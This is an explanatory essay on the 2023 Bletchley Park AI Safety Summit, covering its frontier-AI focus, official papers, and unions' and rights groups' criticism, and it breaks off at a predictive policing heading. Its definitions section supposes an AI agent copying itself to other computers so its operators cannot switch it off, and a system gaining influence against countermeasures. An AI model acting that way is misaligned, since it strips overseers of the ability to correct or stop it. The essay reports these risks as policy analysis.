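# The Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit: its focus on frontier risk and the charge that civil society was shut out

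## What was the Bletchley Park summit?

The AI Safety Summit was the first international summit on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). The United Kingdom hosted it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the estate in Buckinghamshire where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Michelle Donelan, technology secretary under Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, opened the meeting. The government press release that named the venue, *UK to host world first summit on artificial intelligence safety in November* (2023), described Bletchley Park as one of the birthplaces of computer science.

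The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) lists 28 participating countries, including the UK, and the European Union. Michael Frank's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, identifies nine participants that belonged to none of the main groups in which governments had previously discussed AI, namely the G7, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Global Partnership on AI. The nine were China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates.

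The organisers had planned for around 100 people. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) puts attendance at about 150, from governments, companies, universities and civil society (organisations such as charities, unions and campaign groups).

According to the programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), delegates spent most of the first day in eight roundtables. Four covered risks: misuse of the most advanced models, sudden jumps in what they can do, loss of control over them, and their spread through society. The last of these included election disruption, bias, online safety and global inequality. The other four covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. On the second day, Sunak convened a smaller group of governments, companies and experts while Donelan met her foreign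 counterparts.

The governments agreed a joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration, on the first day. On the second day, several countries and companies agreed that governments should test new models before release. The participants also backed a report on the state of the science, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. All these commitments were voluntary.

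The hosts meant the meeting to be the first of several. South Korea agreed to co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months, and France an in-person one a year after Bletchley. Korea's became a two-day event in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, according to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*. France held its summit in Paris in February 2025, later than planned, and India held the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will host the fifth on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the next in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

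### The terms

Much of the later dispute concerns the meaning of a few terms. The introduction to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of the day. In late 2023 the obvious example was GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. It could write computer code, summarise a contract and translate a letter. Narrow AI does one task or a small set of tasks, such as scoring loan applications or playing chess.

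The word "frontier" was already disputed. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had set up an industry body in July 2023 and used the term for models that go beyond the best existing ones. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute on data and AI, dismissed the term as "an undefinable moving-target term" that left existing models out of regulation (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*).

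The government's wording answered only part of this objection. "Match or exceed" covers models already on the market, and *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the summit, confirmed this by naming the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. But older models drop out of the category when better ones appear, however many people still use them. This mattered because the government excluded foundation models (broad models that companies adapt to many uses) from the summit's scope if they were below the frontier, along with low-risk narrow systems. It included a few narrow systems, such as models for bioengineering, because it considered them potentially dangerous.

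The government also limited the kinds of harm on which the summit would concentrate, and it chose two.

Misuse is the risk that someone uses an AI system to do serious damage. An example would be a person with little training making a biological weapon with a chatbot's guidance. It was unclear how much a 2023 model could have helped with this. The UK government reported in its discussion paper that experts disagreed about the size of the danger, and that existing studies had not checked whether a model offered more help than an ordinary web search.

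Loss of control is the risk that an advanced system acts against human intentions and nobody can correct it. For example, an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, might copy itself to other computers so that its operators cannot switch it off. The UK government described two ways control could be lost. People might hand over more and more decisions because the systems are cheaper or better than human staff, until taking those decisions back becomes too difficult. Or a system might act to gain influence, which would require both a disposition to do so and the ability to overcome countermeasures. In October 2023, officials called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

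Either danger could reach a catastrophic scale, killing very many people or disabling a society. Existential risk is narrower still. In its usual sense it means a risk to the survival or long-term future of humanity, for instance an engineered pandemic that leaves no survivors. (US Vice President Kamala Harris, speaking in London during the summit, also applied the word to the ruin of a single life.)

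Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do to people, such as discrimination, unfair dismissal, surveillance, and fake sexual images of real women and girls. For example, a recruitment tool may rank women below equally qualified men because it learned from a company's past hiring. Deleting applicants' sex from the data seldom fixes this, since a model can infer it from names and other details. The UK government described this mechanism in its own paper under the heading "societal harms", a wider category that also covers future damage to jobs and public information.

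The two limits, on systems and on harms, applied separately. The bank's loan-scoring tool fell outside both. A chatbot built on GPT-4 that gave worse advice to women would have met the first limit, as frontier AI, but its bias would have been neither misuse nor loss of control. The main place to discuss it would have been the one roundtable on AI in society.

### Two groups with a claim on ministers

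For years before the summit, most people working on the dangers of AI belonged to one of two loosely connected groups.

The first group consists of researchers, lawyers, trade unionists and campaigners concerned with rights, fairness and work. They study systems already in use and the people those systems score, watch or manage. The group includes the AI Now Institute in New York, which studies the power of technology companies, and the Algorithmic Justice League, an American organisation best known for exposing bias in facial recognition. In *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, the technology researcher Stephanie Hare said that some of the greatest harms from bias and discrimination were already occurring in policing, healthcare, education, financial services and the creative industry. The group favours audits,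 regulators with the power to punish, and a right to challenge decisions, which mostly place obligations on whoever uses a system.

By early 2023 many official texts addressed these concerns. The OECD adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019, which informed the principles of the G20 group of large economies, and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, adopted one on the ethics of AI in 2021. The Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, was negotiating a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy. The European Commission had proposed an AI Act with duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. San Francisco had gone further on facial recognition, barring its own agencies from using it in 2019.

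This record was weaker than it looks. Governments negotiated those texts, and companies lobbied alongside the campaigners, so the campaigners can't take all the credit. The OECD and UNESCO recommendations are not binding, and the treaty and the AI Act were still drafts. In March 2023 the British government proposed leaving AI to existing regulators, initially without a new statute.

The second group consists of computer scientists, philosophers and policy researchers concerned mainly that AI systems more capable than today's could cause a catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center in California tested whether language models could carry out tasks on their own that would make them hard to control. The Centre for AI Safety, also in California, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, produced both research and public statements. Britain had the Centre for the Governance of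 AI in Oxford and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. Because the systems they feared did not yet exist, these researchers relied on laboratory tests, trends in what models could do, and arguments about what would follow if the trends continued. They mainly wanted oversight of the few companies building the largest models before those models were released.

They had achieved much less in policy. The UK government said in one sentence of its 2021 National AI Strategy that it took the long-term risk from advanced AI seriously, but no major government yet required companies to test models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and eight days later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful. The argument, previously confined mostly to research institutes,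 was now on front pages.

In the spring of 2023 both groups were addressing the same ministers, who were new to the subject. They competed partly because a government has few officials who understand AI and limited parliamentary time. They also wanted different measures. One group wanted protections for job applicants, such as rules for employers that use hiring tools, while the other wanted laboratory tests for bioweapon knowledge, and neither measure does much about the other group's concern.

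Suspicion made this worse, because many on the rights side thought that talk of future catastrophe suited the companies by drawing attention away from products already on sale. CSIS found civil rights and labour groups worried that policymakers were abandoning their causes. Researchers who study catastrophic risks replied that a government that waits for proof of a disaster on that scale will get the proof too late. Ministers could in principle listen to both groups, but at a two-day meeting for about 100 people, more time on one subject left less for the other.

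The division was never complete. Bengio helped to write the Montréal Declaration of 2018, a set of ethical principles covering privacy and equity, and he also signed the letter calling for a pause. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published guidance on AI ethics and safety for public bodies in 2019 and hosted an official pre-summit event on AI safety in October 2023. The panel that commented on the government's discussion paper was mixed too. It included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center; Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for challenging exaggerated claims about AI; and William Isaac of Google DeepMind, who had earlier co-written a study of bias in predictive policing. The panel members only gave comments, and the UK government stated that the paper did not represent their views.

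Officials also wrote in that paper that discrimination by a biased model "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem", alignment being the work of making a system's behaviour match human intentions. This idea ought to have appealed to both groups, since it treats the hiring tool and the runaway agent as having the same fault at very different scales. Both groups also had allies on the official attendee list, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which lists the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute under the same heading as the Centre for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute.

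### Dates

- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter calling for a pause.
- 29 March 2023: The UK government publishes its white paper on AI regulation.
- 30 May 2023: The Centre for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- 7 June 2023: Sunak announces that the UK will host a summit on AI safety.
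- 24 August 2023: The UK government names Bletchley Park as the venue.
- 4 September 2023: The UK government announces five objectives for the summit.
- September 2023: The UK government renames its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- 25 September 2023: The UK government publishes its introduction to the summit, with the definition of frontier AI.
- 25 October 2023: The UK government publishes its discussion paper on frontier AI.
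- 26 October 2023: Sunak gives a speech on AI and announces an AI Safety Institute.
- 30 October 2023: The AI Fringe, a separate week of public events, opens. More than 100 unions, rights groups, experts and campaigners publish an open letter to Sunak. US President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- 1 November 2023: The summit opens, and the governments agree the Bletchley Declaration. Harris speaks at the US embassy in London.
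- 2 November 2023: The summit ends.
- 21–22 May 2024: South Korea and the UK host the AI Seoul Summit.
- 23 October 2024: New Zealand joins the declaration, as the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) records.
- 10–11 February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- 14 February 2025: The UK government renames the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
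- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

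## Why did the UK government centre the summit on frontier AI?

In March 2023 the British government briefly mentioned existential risk from AI in a box in a white paper. On 26 October Rishi Sunak quoted a warning about human extinction in a speech at the Royal Society, and the following week he hosted a summit on the most advanced models. The official papers from those seven months show fairly clearly how the policy changed, but the reasons are harder to establish because ministers probably had several motives and wrote down only some of them.

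### From the white paper to the June announcement

The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) proposed regulating the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Existing regulators would each apply five principles, including fairness and a way to contest decisions, in their own field. For the summit, officials did almost the reverse, starting from the power of the model and paying much less attention to who was using it and for what.

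The government mentioned existential risk in its plans for a new central team to track dangers that fell between regulators. The team would cover "high impact but low probability" risks, such as existential risk from artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system as capable as a person at most intellectual work) and biosecurity risks from AI. The government added that a pro-innovation approach meant tolerating some risk. *Response AI regulation white paper*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, quotes a researcher who found the passage encouraging and looked forward to advising the government.

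In April Sunak and his technology secretary announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Its job was to build up Britain's capability faster in the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. insideHPC's *UK Announces £100M for AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023) reports that the money would pay for infrastructure and for AI in public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers also wanted the taskforce to set a global standard for AI safety, but they mentioned the economy first.

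In June, Sunak's government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had published an essay on AI in the Financial Times, to chair the taskforce. The government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, now listed "vital AI safety research" first among the taskforce's duties. Hogarth would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

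By then Sunak had also heard from the companies. On 24 May he and Chloe Smith, then technology secretary, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Their joint statement, in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists the risks they discussed, "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The Centre for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction came out six days later, so it can't have introduced the idea to Downing Street.

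The statement made the subject urgent. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and hundreds of scientists and executives signed it. Policymakers were "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). He announced it on 7 June, while visiting Washington to meet President Biden. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* cited the experts' warning from the week before as part of the background.

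### How the focus narrowed

In June the summit had a broad subject, "the risks of AI, including frontier systems". The August announcement of the venue, which Bletchley Park (2023) also published, emphasised risks "especially at the frontier of development". On 4 September the UK government limited the focus to risks that the most powerful systems create or make significantly worse, and gave the example of information that could help someone make a biological weapon. Three weeks later officials named two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control.

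The five objectives, also published on 4 September, had the same focus. The first four were a shared understanding of frontier risks, a process for international cooperation on them, safety measures for individual organisations, and joint research, including on how to test what models can do. The fifth was to show how safe AI could do good around the world. The government presented the objectives as part of an ongoing consultation, and Donelan had met a cross-section of civil society groups the week before. By the end of the month, the scope was narrower.

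The taskforce's focus also shifted toward safety. In April, ministers had announced its £100 million largely for infrastructure and public services. On 12 June, Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, counted the same money as spending on AI safety and claimed that no other government was spending more. He also said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised early or priority access to their models for safety research.

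On 7 September Hogarth renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its *First progress report* (2023), he justified the name by citing the risks of frontier AI, saying that a system that approached human ability at writing software could worsen cyberattacks, and one that became better at modelling biology could worsen biological threats. Ministers similarly said in a statement to Parliament that the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating such risks.

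Hogarth's report also names the first seven people he had recruited to the advisory board. They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, along with three national security officials, who were the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser and the chief scientific adviser for national security. The others were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and Matt Clifford, a technology investor who was also one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. None came from a trade union, an equality regulator or a rights group. The taskforce had not dropped social harms entirely, since one partner organisation, the Collective Intelligence Project, was to help design "social evaluations" of models. But most of its early expertise was in security and the control of advanced systems, so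 its findings were likely to be about those subjects.

### The scope document

The UK government published its introduction to the summit on 25 September and last updated it on 31 October, the day before the delegates met. The government began by defining safety broadly, as preventing and reducing harms from AI, while noting that the term had no agreed definition. The harms could be deliberate or accidental; physical, psychological or economic; and could affect one person or the whole world. Under this definition, a hiring tool that rejects a woman because of her sex causes harm.

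The officials then narrowed the subject by asking which harms were most likely to come from frontier AI. They identified a small set, illustrated in a diagram, that would come mostly from frontier models and in a few cases from very specific narrow systems. They focused on two categories, misuse (including interference with critical systems) and loss of control.

The case for urgency was that companies might soon release models many times more powerful than existing ones, that even the builders could not always predict what such models would be able to do, and that the models would by default be available to a wide range of people, some of them hostile. Officials said they included a few narrow systems because nobody could know in advance whether the most dangerous AI would be narrow or general.

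The government dealt with the other risks of AI in one paragraph. It wrote that misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation were "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country's own policies. The international processes were those of the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the Council of Europe, and the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 had begun that year. In the UK, it pointed to the white paper and to wider work across government. It said the summit should complement these efforts rather than duplicate them, and that it did not mean to minimise the wider risks.

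Other bodies were working on bias and discrimination, as the paragraph says. Its claim that they were the best place for this work is a judgement, which officials supported only by saying they wanted to avoid duplication. The domestic half of the claim was weaker, because the white paper gave regulators principles to apply but no new powers.

Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, exposed one gap at a hearing a week after the summit (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). He asked Emran Mian, a director general in the technology department, about a voluntary government standard under which public bodies record how they use algorithms. Clark said that the standard had produced only six records in more than a year and that the white paper did not mention it. Mian accepted that the work needed to go further.

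Officials acknowledged in the same paragraph that AI "both at the frontier and not" could cause these wider harms, so a focus on frontier AI did not by itself exclude them. Mass automation is the oddest item on the list. If models were about to become many times more powerful, they could presumably do many more people's jobs, and the case for urgency would apply to employment as much as to bioweapons. The exclusion therefore depended on the claim that others were handling these subjects, and whether that division of labour was sound became one of the main points of dispute.

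Officials wanted a small discussion at Bletchley, and promised that "wider engagement" would cover important issues left off the summit's agenda. This included workshops with the British Academy, the Royal Society and the trade association techUK, a workshop at the Alan Turing Institute, and online question sessions with Clifford and Donelan.

### The discussion paper and Sunak's speech

By mid-October Sunak was trying to get other governments to adopt the same emphasis. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that he wanted countries at the summit to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm".

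The government published its discussion paper on frontier AI on 25 October to give delegates a common starting point. Sunak called it a highly unusual step for a government to publish its own analysis of the risks, which included an assessment by the intelligence agencies. In its response to the consultation on the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government later credited the discussion paper and related reports with laying the groundwork for an international agreement on assessing the science.

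The paper covered a wider range of risks than the summit's agenda, including societal harms that the scope document had left to other forums. It was also more cautious, describing the dangers of bioweapons and loss of control as disputed. The summit's focus therefore did not rest on a finding by the government's own analysts that the catastrophic risks were proven.

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak (2023) said that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of it. He quoted the extinction statement in full, then said that nobody needed to lose sleep over this now and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that leaders still had to act because the outcome would be so serious, even if it was improbable. He also stressed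 that many of the biggest developers were themselves issuing the warnings.

It is reasonable to prepare for a rare disaster before it happens, as governments do for pandemics. But the case for doing so depends on how much one trusts the people giving the warning. Here, the developers knew the models best and also had a commercial interest in how governments saw them.

Sunak offered testing in place of legislation. He said companies were the only ones checking the safety of their models and should not be "marking their own homework", so the government would set up an AI Safety Institute. Britain would not rush to regulate, he argued, because it believed in innovation and because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The last argument was fair for future frontier models, but it is much weaker for a biased recruitment tool, because the cause of the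 bias was well known and discrimination was already illegal.

The speech was also broader than the September document. Sunak said that the institute would look at "social harms like bias and misinformation" as well as the gravest dangers. More than 100 unions, rights groups, experts and campaigners published their open letter four days later, so he could not have been responding to it when he included bias, though he might have been responding to earlier criticism.

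### The reasons Clifford gave to MPs

Clifford gave the fullest official explanation on 8 November, when he and Mian appeared before Clark's committee. He was two days from the end of his appointment and had good reason to present the summit as a success. His account is therefore not neutral, but it is more specific than anything in the September papers.

GPT-4 was rumoured to have cost about $60 million to train. Clifford, who described the summer of 2023 as "the calm before the storm", expected companies to release models in 2024 with between 10 and 100 times that investment, which would mean roughly $600 million to $6 billion for a single model. He said more investment generally produced more capable systems, but neither governments nor developers could tell in advance what a particular model would be able to do, especially in a specialised field such as biology.

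The government based its case on the next generation of models. Clifford told the MPs that the risk from existing models was "relatively low", and that it was still unclear whether a model could help someone plan a biological attack from start to finish. A critic could reasonably say that he was putting predicted harms above injuries people had already suffered. He would answer that if the new models arrived within a year, a government that wanted to test them had to reach an agreement with the companies before then. This timing was also why Britain pushed for the next summit to be held after six months rather than twelve.

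Clifford then argued that governments had to do some of the testing. He thought OpenAI had acted responsibly in spending about six months checking GPT-4 before release, mostly with its own staff. But a private company does not know enough about the most serious cyber and biological threats to test for them properly, since much of that knowledge is secret. OpenAI had also faced little competition at the time, whereas a company with rivals would lose a month of sales for every extra month of testing.

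I find no weak link in the first half of this argument as far as misuse goes.

Intelligence agencies hold information that no company or university has. This argument is weaker for loss of control, because the taskforce's partner for that work was a non-profit, ARC Evals, which had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems for the ability to copy themselves and adapt without help.

Clifford and Mian also repeated the claim that other forums had left a gap. Clifford acknowledged that the G7, the UN and the OECD were discussing AI, but said nobody had put safety at the centre. He admitted that, in the summer, the organisers would probably have been content just to get the subject onto the international agenda.

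### Was bias a safety risk?

Clark asked Clifford whether unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk. "I think it is a safety risk," Clifford replied. He grouped bias with electoral interference and misinformation as existing risks that more capable systems could make much worse, and said the summit had held a session on them.

Clifford's November account differs from the September scope document more in emphasis than in definition. The document's broad definition of safety already included bias, but officials had left bias to others they considered better placed to handle it. Clifford presented it as part of the summit's subject. Both accounts can be true, since the programme included one roundtable on AI in society, but a reader of the September document would not have expected his description.

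The officials were not entirely consistent, even within the hearing. Clifford later said that governments still disagreed about how far bias and unequal economic effects should count as safety issues. Mian contrasted safety with "non-safety issues", meaning problems that arise when organisations use AI, and said that existing regulators would deal with those. But when Clark pressed him about software that screens tenants, he answered that safety included problems "that are presenting now". Throughout, the practical policy was to put new money and staff into testing frontier models and leave the rest to existing regulators.

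### Other explanations

Sunak and his officials also openly sought benefits for Britain. Before the Washington visit, Sunak hoped for a global AI regulator based in the UK and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, according to ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023). Five days after the announcement, Sunak said he wanted to make the country "the geographical home, of global AI safety regulation".

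This ambition explains why Britain wanted to host a summit, but it explains the choice of frontier AI only if Britain had a better chance of leading on a new subject than on an old one. The European Union was well ahead with legislation on high-risk uses, while Britain had Google DeepMind's headquarters, a funded taskforce and promises of access to models. This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference, and none of the official texts makes the comparison in those terms.

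The government's wish to attract AI companies is just as well documented. Its June announcement noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had opened offices in London and that Palantir, an American data company, would base its European AI work in Britain. In an October speech, Sunak argued that leadership in safe AI would bring more jobs and investment, and said he would not rush to regulate. Mian told MPs that the government had no evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed, and so saw no need for the AI bill the committee had recommended.

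The documents do not establish that ministers chose distant dangers to avoid regulating present ones, though critics could infer this from these facts. The government had already decided against early legislation in March, before it had a summit to plan, so it did not need frontier risk as an excuse. A focus on frontier AI did suit that decision, because voluntary testing required no new law. The focus also placed what Clifford called "quite intrusive" demands on the companies Sunak was courting, although they remained free to refuse.

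The evidence that Sunak was motivated by his legacy is weaker. He did think about how history would see his government. At London Tech Week he recalled that ministers had funded Charles Babbage's calculating machine, and hoped that researchers in 200 years would find the same courage in his own administration. The New World's *Here's why Rishi Sunak is really talking about the dangers of AI* predicted that he would lose the next election and take a job in Silicon Valley, but this is an opinion writer's guess about a private motive. Even if Sunak did hope for such a job, a summit on almost any aspect of AI could have served that purpose.

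The most contentious explanation concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement regard an AI catastrophe as one of the world's most important problems. In September 2023, Laurie Clarke's Politico article "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans" reported on advisers with links to the movement.

Others made similar charges. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* cites Clarke's article to support the measured claim that concern about existential risk often overshadowed the material harms of corporate AI in 2023 policy debates. *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023), an opinion piece in the British online magazine spiked, said "the weirdos have captured Westminster" and attributed the movement's respectability to money from Silicon Valley billionaires.

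The Centre for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement in May, was an official partner of the taskforce by September. Hogarth hired researchers who had worked there and at Redwood Research, another organisation concerned with the control of advanced AI. When Hogarth arrived, the technology department's only frontier AI researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had interrupted his doctorate to join in April. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of the government's efforts. A very small number of specialists could evidently have a large effect in a department of about 1,500 civil servants.

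This is good evidence that people worried about advanced AI shaped the policy, but poor evidence that a movement captured it. Hogarth's report does not mention effective altruism, and someone can fear an AI catastrophe without belonging to a movement. Groups concerned with extreme risks were also not new to ministers in 2023. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which had been pressing the government on these risks, openly submitted its views on the white paper. Its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* observed that a lot had happened since March, including greater concern about the effects of AI on whole societies.

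The order of events counts against the stronger versions of the charge. The researchers had made much the same arguments for years, but had received only a sentence in a national strategy and a passage in a white paper. In the ten weeks between the white paper and the announcement of the summit, the heads of the leading companies discussed existential threats with the prime minister, and hundreds of experts signed a public warning. The government suddenly wanted a plan for testing models, so advisers who already had one were useful. They probably had a great deal of influence on the summit's agenda, but rather less on Sunak's decision to hold it.

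## What did the unions and campaign groups object to?

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak that called the summit "a missed opportunity". Three British groups coordinated the letter: Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say in decisions about data and AI; the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 unions with 5.5 million members; and the Open Rights Group, which works on privacy and free expression online. The TUC published the full text, about 300 words, with its press release.

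The unions were the largest bloc of signatories by membership. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* gives memberships of 12.5 million workers for the American federation AFL-CIO, 45 million for the European Trade Union Confederation and 191 million for the International Trade Union Confederation. These totals overlap because national federations also belong to the international ones, and a federation's signature is weak evidence of what its members think about AI. Other signatories included British unions such as Unite, Unison, Prospect and the National Union of Journalists, along with Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, the AI Now Institute and Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox.

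Ministers could not easily dismiss all the signatories as outsiders. Tabitha Goldstaub had chaired the AI Council, which advised the government. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had been interim chair of the advisory board of the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The government had quietly disbanded that board in early September.

### The three charges

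The signatories complained that the people most affected by AI had been kept out, that the agenda favoured remote risks, and that the companies building the systems were shaping the rules. The government could have addressed any one of these complaints without addressing the others. For example, it could have invited trade unionists to discuss bioweapons, or held a meeting on biased hiring tools with only ministers and software companies.

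On representation, the letter was more careful than some of the comments issued with it. The signatories wrote that civil society's involvement had been "selective and limited", which concedes that there was some. Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, said that unions and wider civil society had been "denied proper representation". Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group went further in Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, saying that the government had excluded people who were experiencing harms, along with "critical expert and activist voices". (The official attendee list bears out some of this and contradicts some of it.)

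The signatories described the summit as "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks' of 'frontier' AI systems". That description of the official scope is loose, because a chatbot-assisted cyberattack need not threaten humanity's survival, and officials expected the models that worried them within a year. But the signatories were right that the agenda was unbalanced, given how much officials had left to other forums. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute thought the government had already broadened it a little. He told PoliticsHome, in *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit*, that the original plan was "very much about existential risk and biosecurity" and that ministers had since added subjects such as misinformation.

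The complaint about companies was the least developed. The signatories wrote that frontier systems were "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules", but gave no example of a rule that a company had shaped. Sunak's meeting with three chief executives in May lends the charge some support because it shows that they had access, but it doesn't show what they gained from it.

The signatories ended the letter by asking for "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the work to follow. They did not ask for any particular law. They said that dealing successfully with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

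They did not explain how. A dozen organisations and experts who were attending the summit made a fuller version of the argument in AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*. They said that a society without the institutions, laws and powers to deal with today's problems would be unprepared for tomorrow's. This is persuasive for general regulatory tools. A regulator that can demand a company's test results could use that power over a hiring tool now and a far more capable model later. The argument is less persuasive for specialised work, because a right to appeal against a loan refusal would not reveal whether a chatbot can help someone grow a pathogen.

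The signatories gave each present harm no more than a sentence and cited no cases, although cases were not hard to find.

### Dismissal by algorithm

A company such as Uber records its drivers' journeys, log-ins and locations, and uses software to look for patterns that suggest fraud. It can close the account of any driver the software flags. The driver loses his income and may never learn which data counted against him, so he has little basis for contesting the decision. Mary Towers, a policy officer at the TUC, said more generally in Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* that software that manages people can fail to take context into account, and that workers find its decisions hard to challenge.

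In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of several drivers, some of them British, whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. The judges found that the staff had played little more than a symbolic part, so these were automated decisions and Uber owed the drivers an explanation. Worker Info Exchange, which helps app-based workers obtain their data and which signed the letter to Sunak, had supported the claim.

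EU and British law have since diverged. A 2024 EU directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, allows only a human to decide to close a platform worker's account. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the limits on automated decisions, giving companies more freedom to make important decisions without human involvement, provided they tell the person affected and offer a way to contest the result.

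### Unfair profiling for loans

A lender's scoring model uses the records of earlier borrowers to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay. If people in one district defaulted more often, the model can mark down a reliable applicant for living there. If most of the district's residents belong to one ethnic group, the postcode can also act as a proxy for ethnicity, just as a name can be a proxy for sex.

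In 2018, Finland's equality tribunal ruled that a credit company, Svea Ekonomi, had discriminated against a man by refusing him credit on the basis of his age, sex, native language and place of residence, without looking at his income or payment record. The tribunal noted that he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or if his first language had been Swedish. It prohibited the practice. The scoring method was crude by the standards of 2023, which helps the signatories' case because it shows that this kind of harm doesn't require frontier AI.

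In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that lenders rely on heavily. The credit-scoring duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 start much later than the Act itself. Disputes continue in the United States. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the attorney general of Massachusetts that its model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, partly by using the average default rate at an applicant's college.

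### Biometric surveillance

With live facial recognition, police cameras scan everyone who walks past, and software compares each face with a watchlist. One objection is that officers are in effect checking the identity of thousands of people they do not suspect of anything. Another is that the software makes mistakes, and may make more with women or Black people, depending on the system and its settings.

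Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police after the force had twice used its cameras where he was present, once while he was shopping and once at a protest. Liberty represented him. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully, because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, and the force had not done enough to check the software for racial or sexual bias. The judges did not rule out the technology, and they rejected his argument that the intrusion on him had been disproportionate.

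British police now use facial recognition much more. In August 2025 the Home Office announced ten new facial recognition vans for seven forces, and in December it opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework. The EU is stricter. Since February 2025 its AI Act has barred police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people or suspects in serious crimes.

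### Predictive policing

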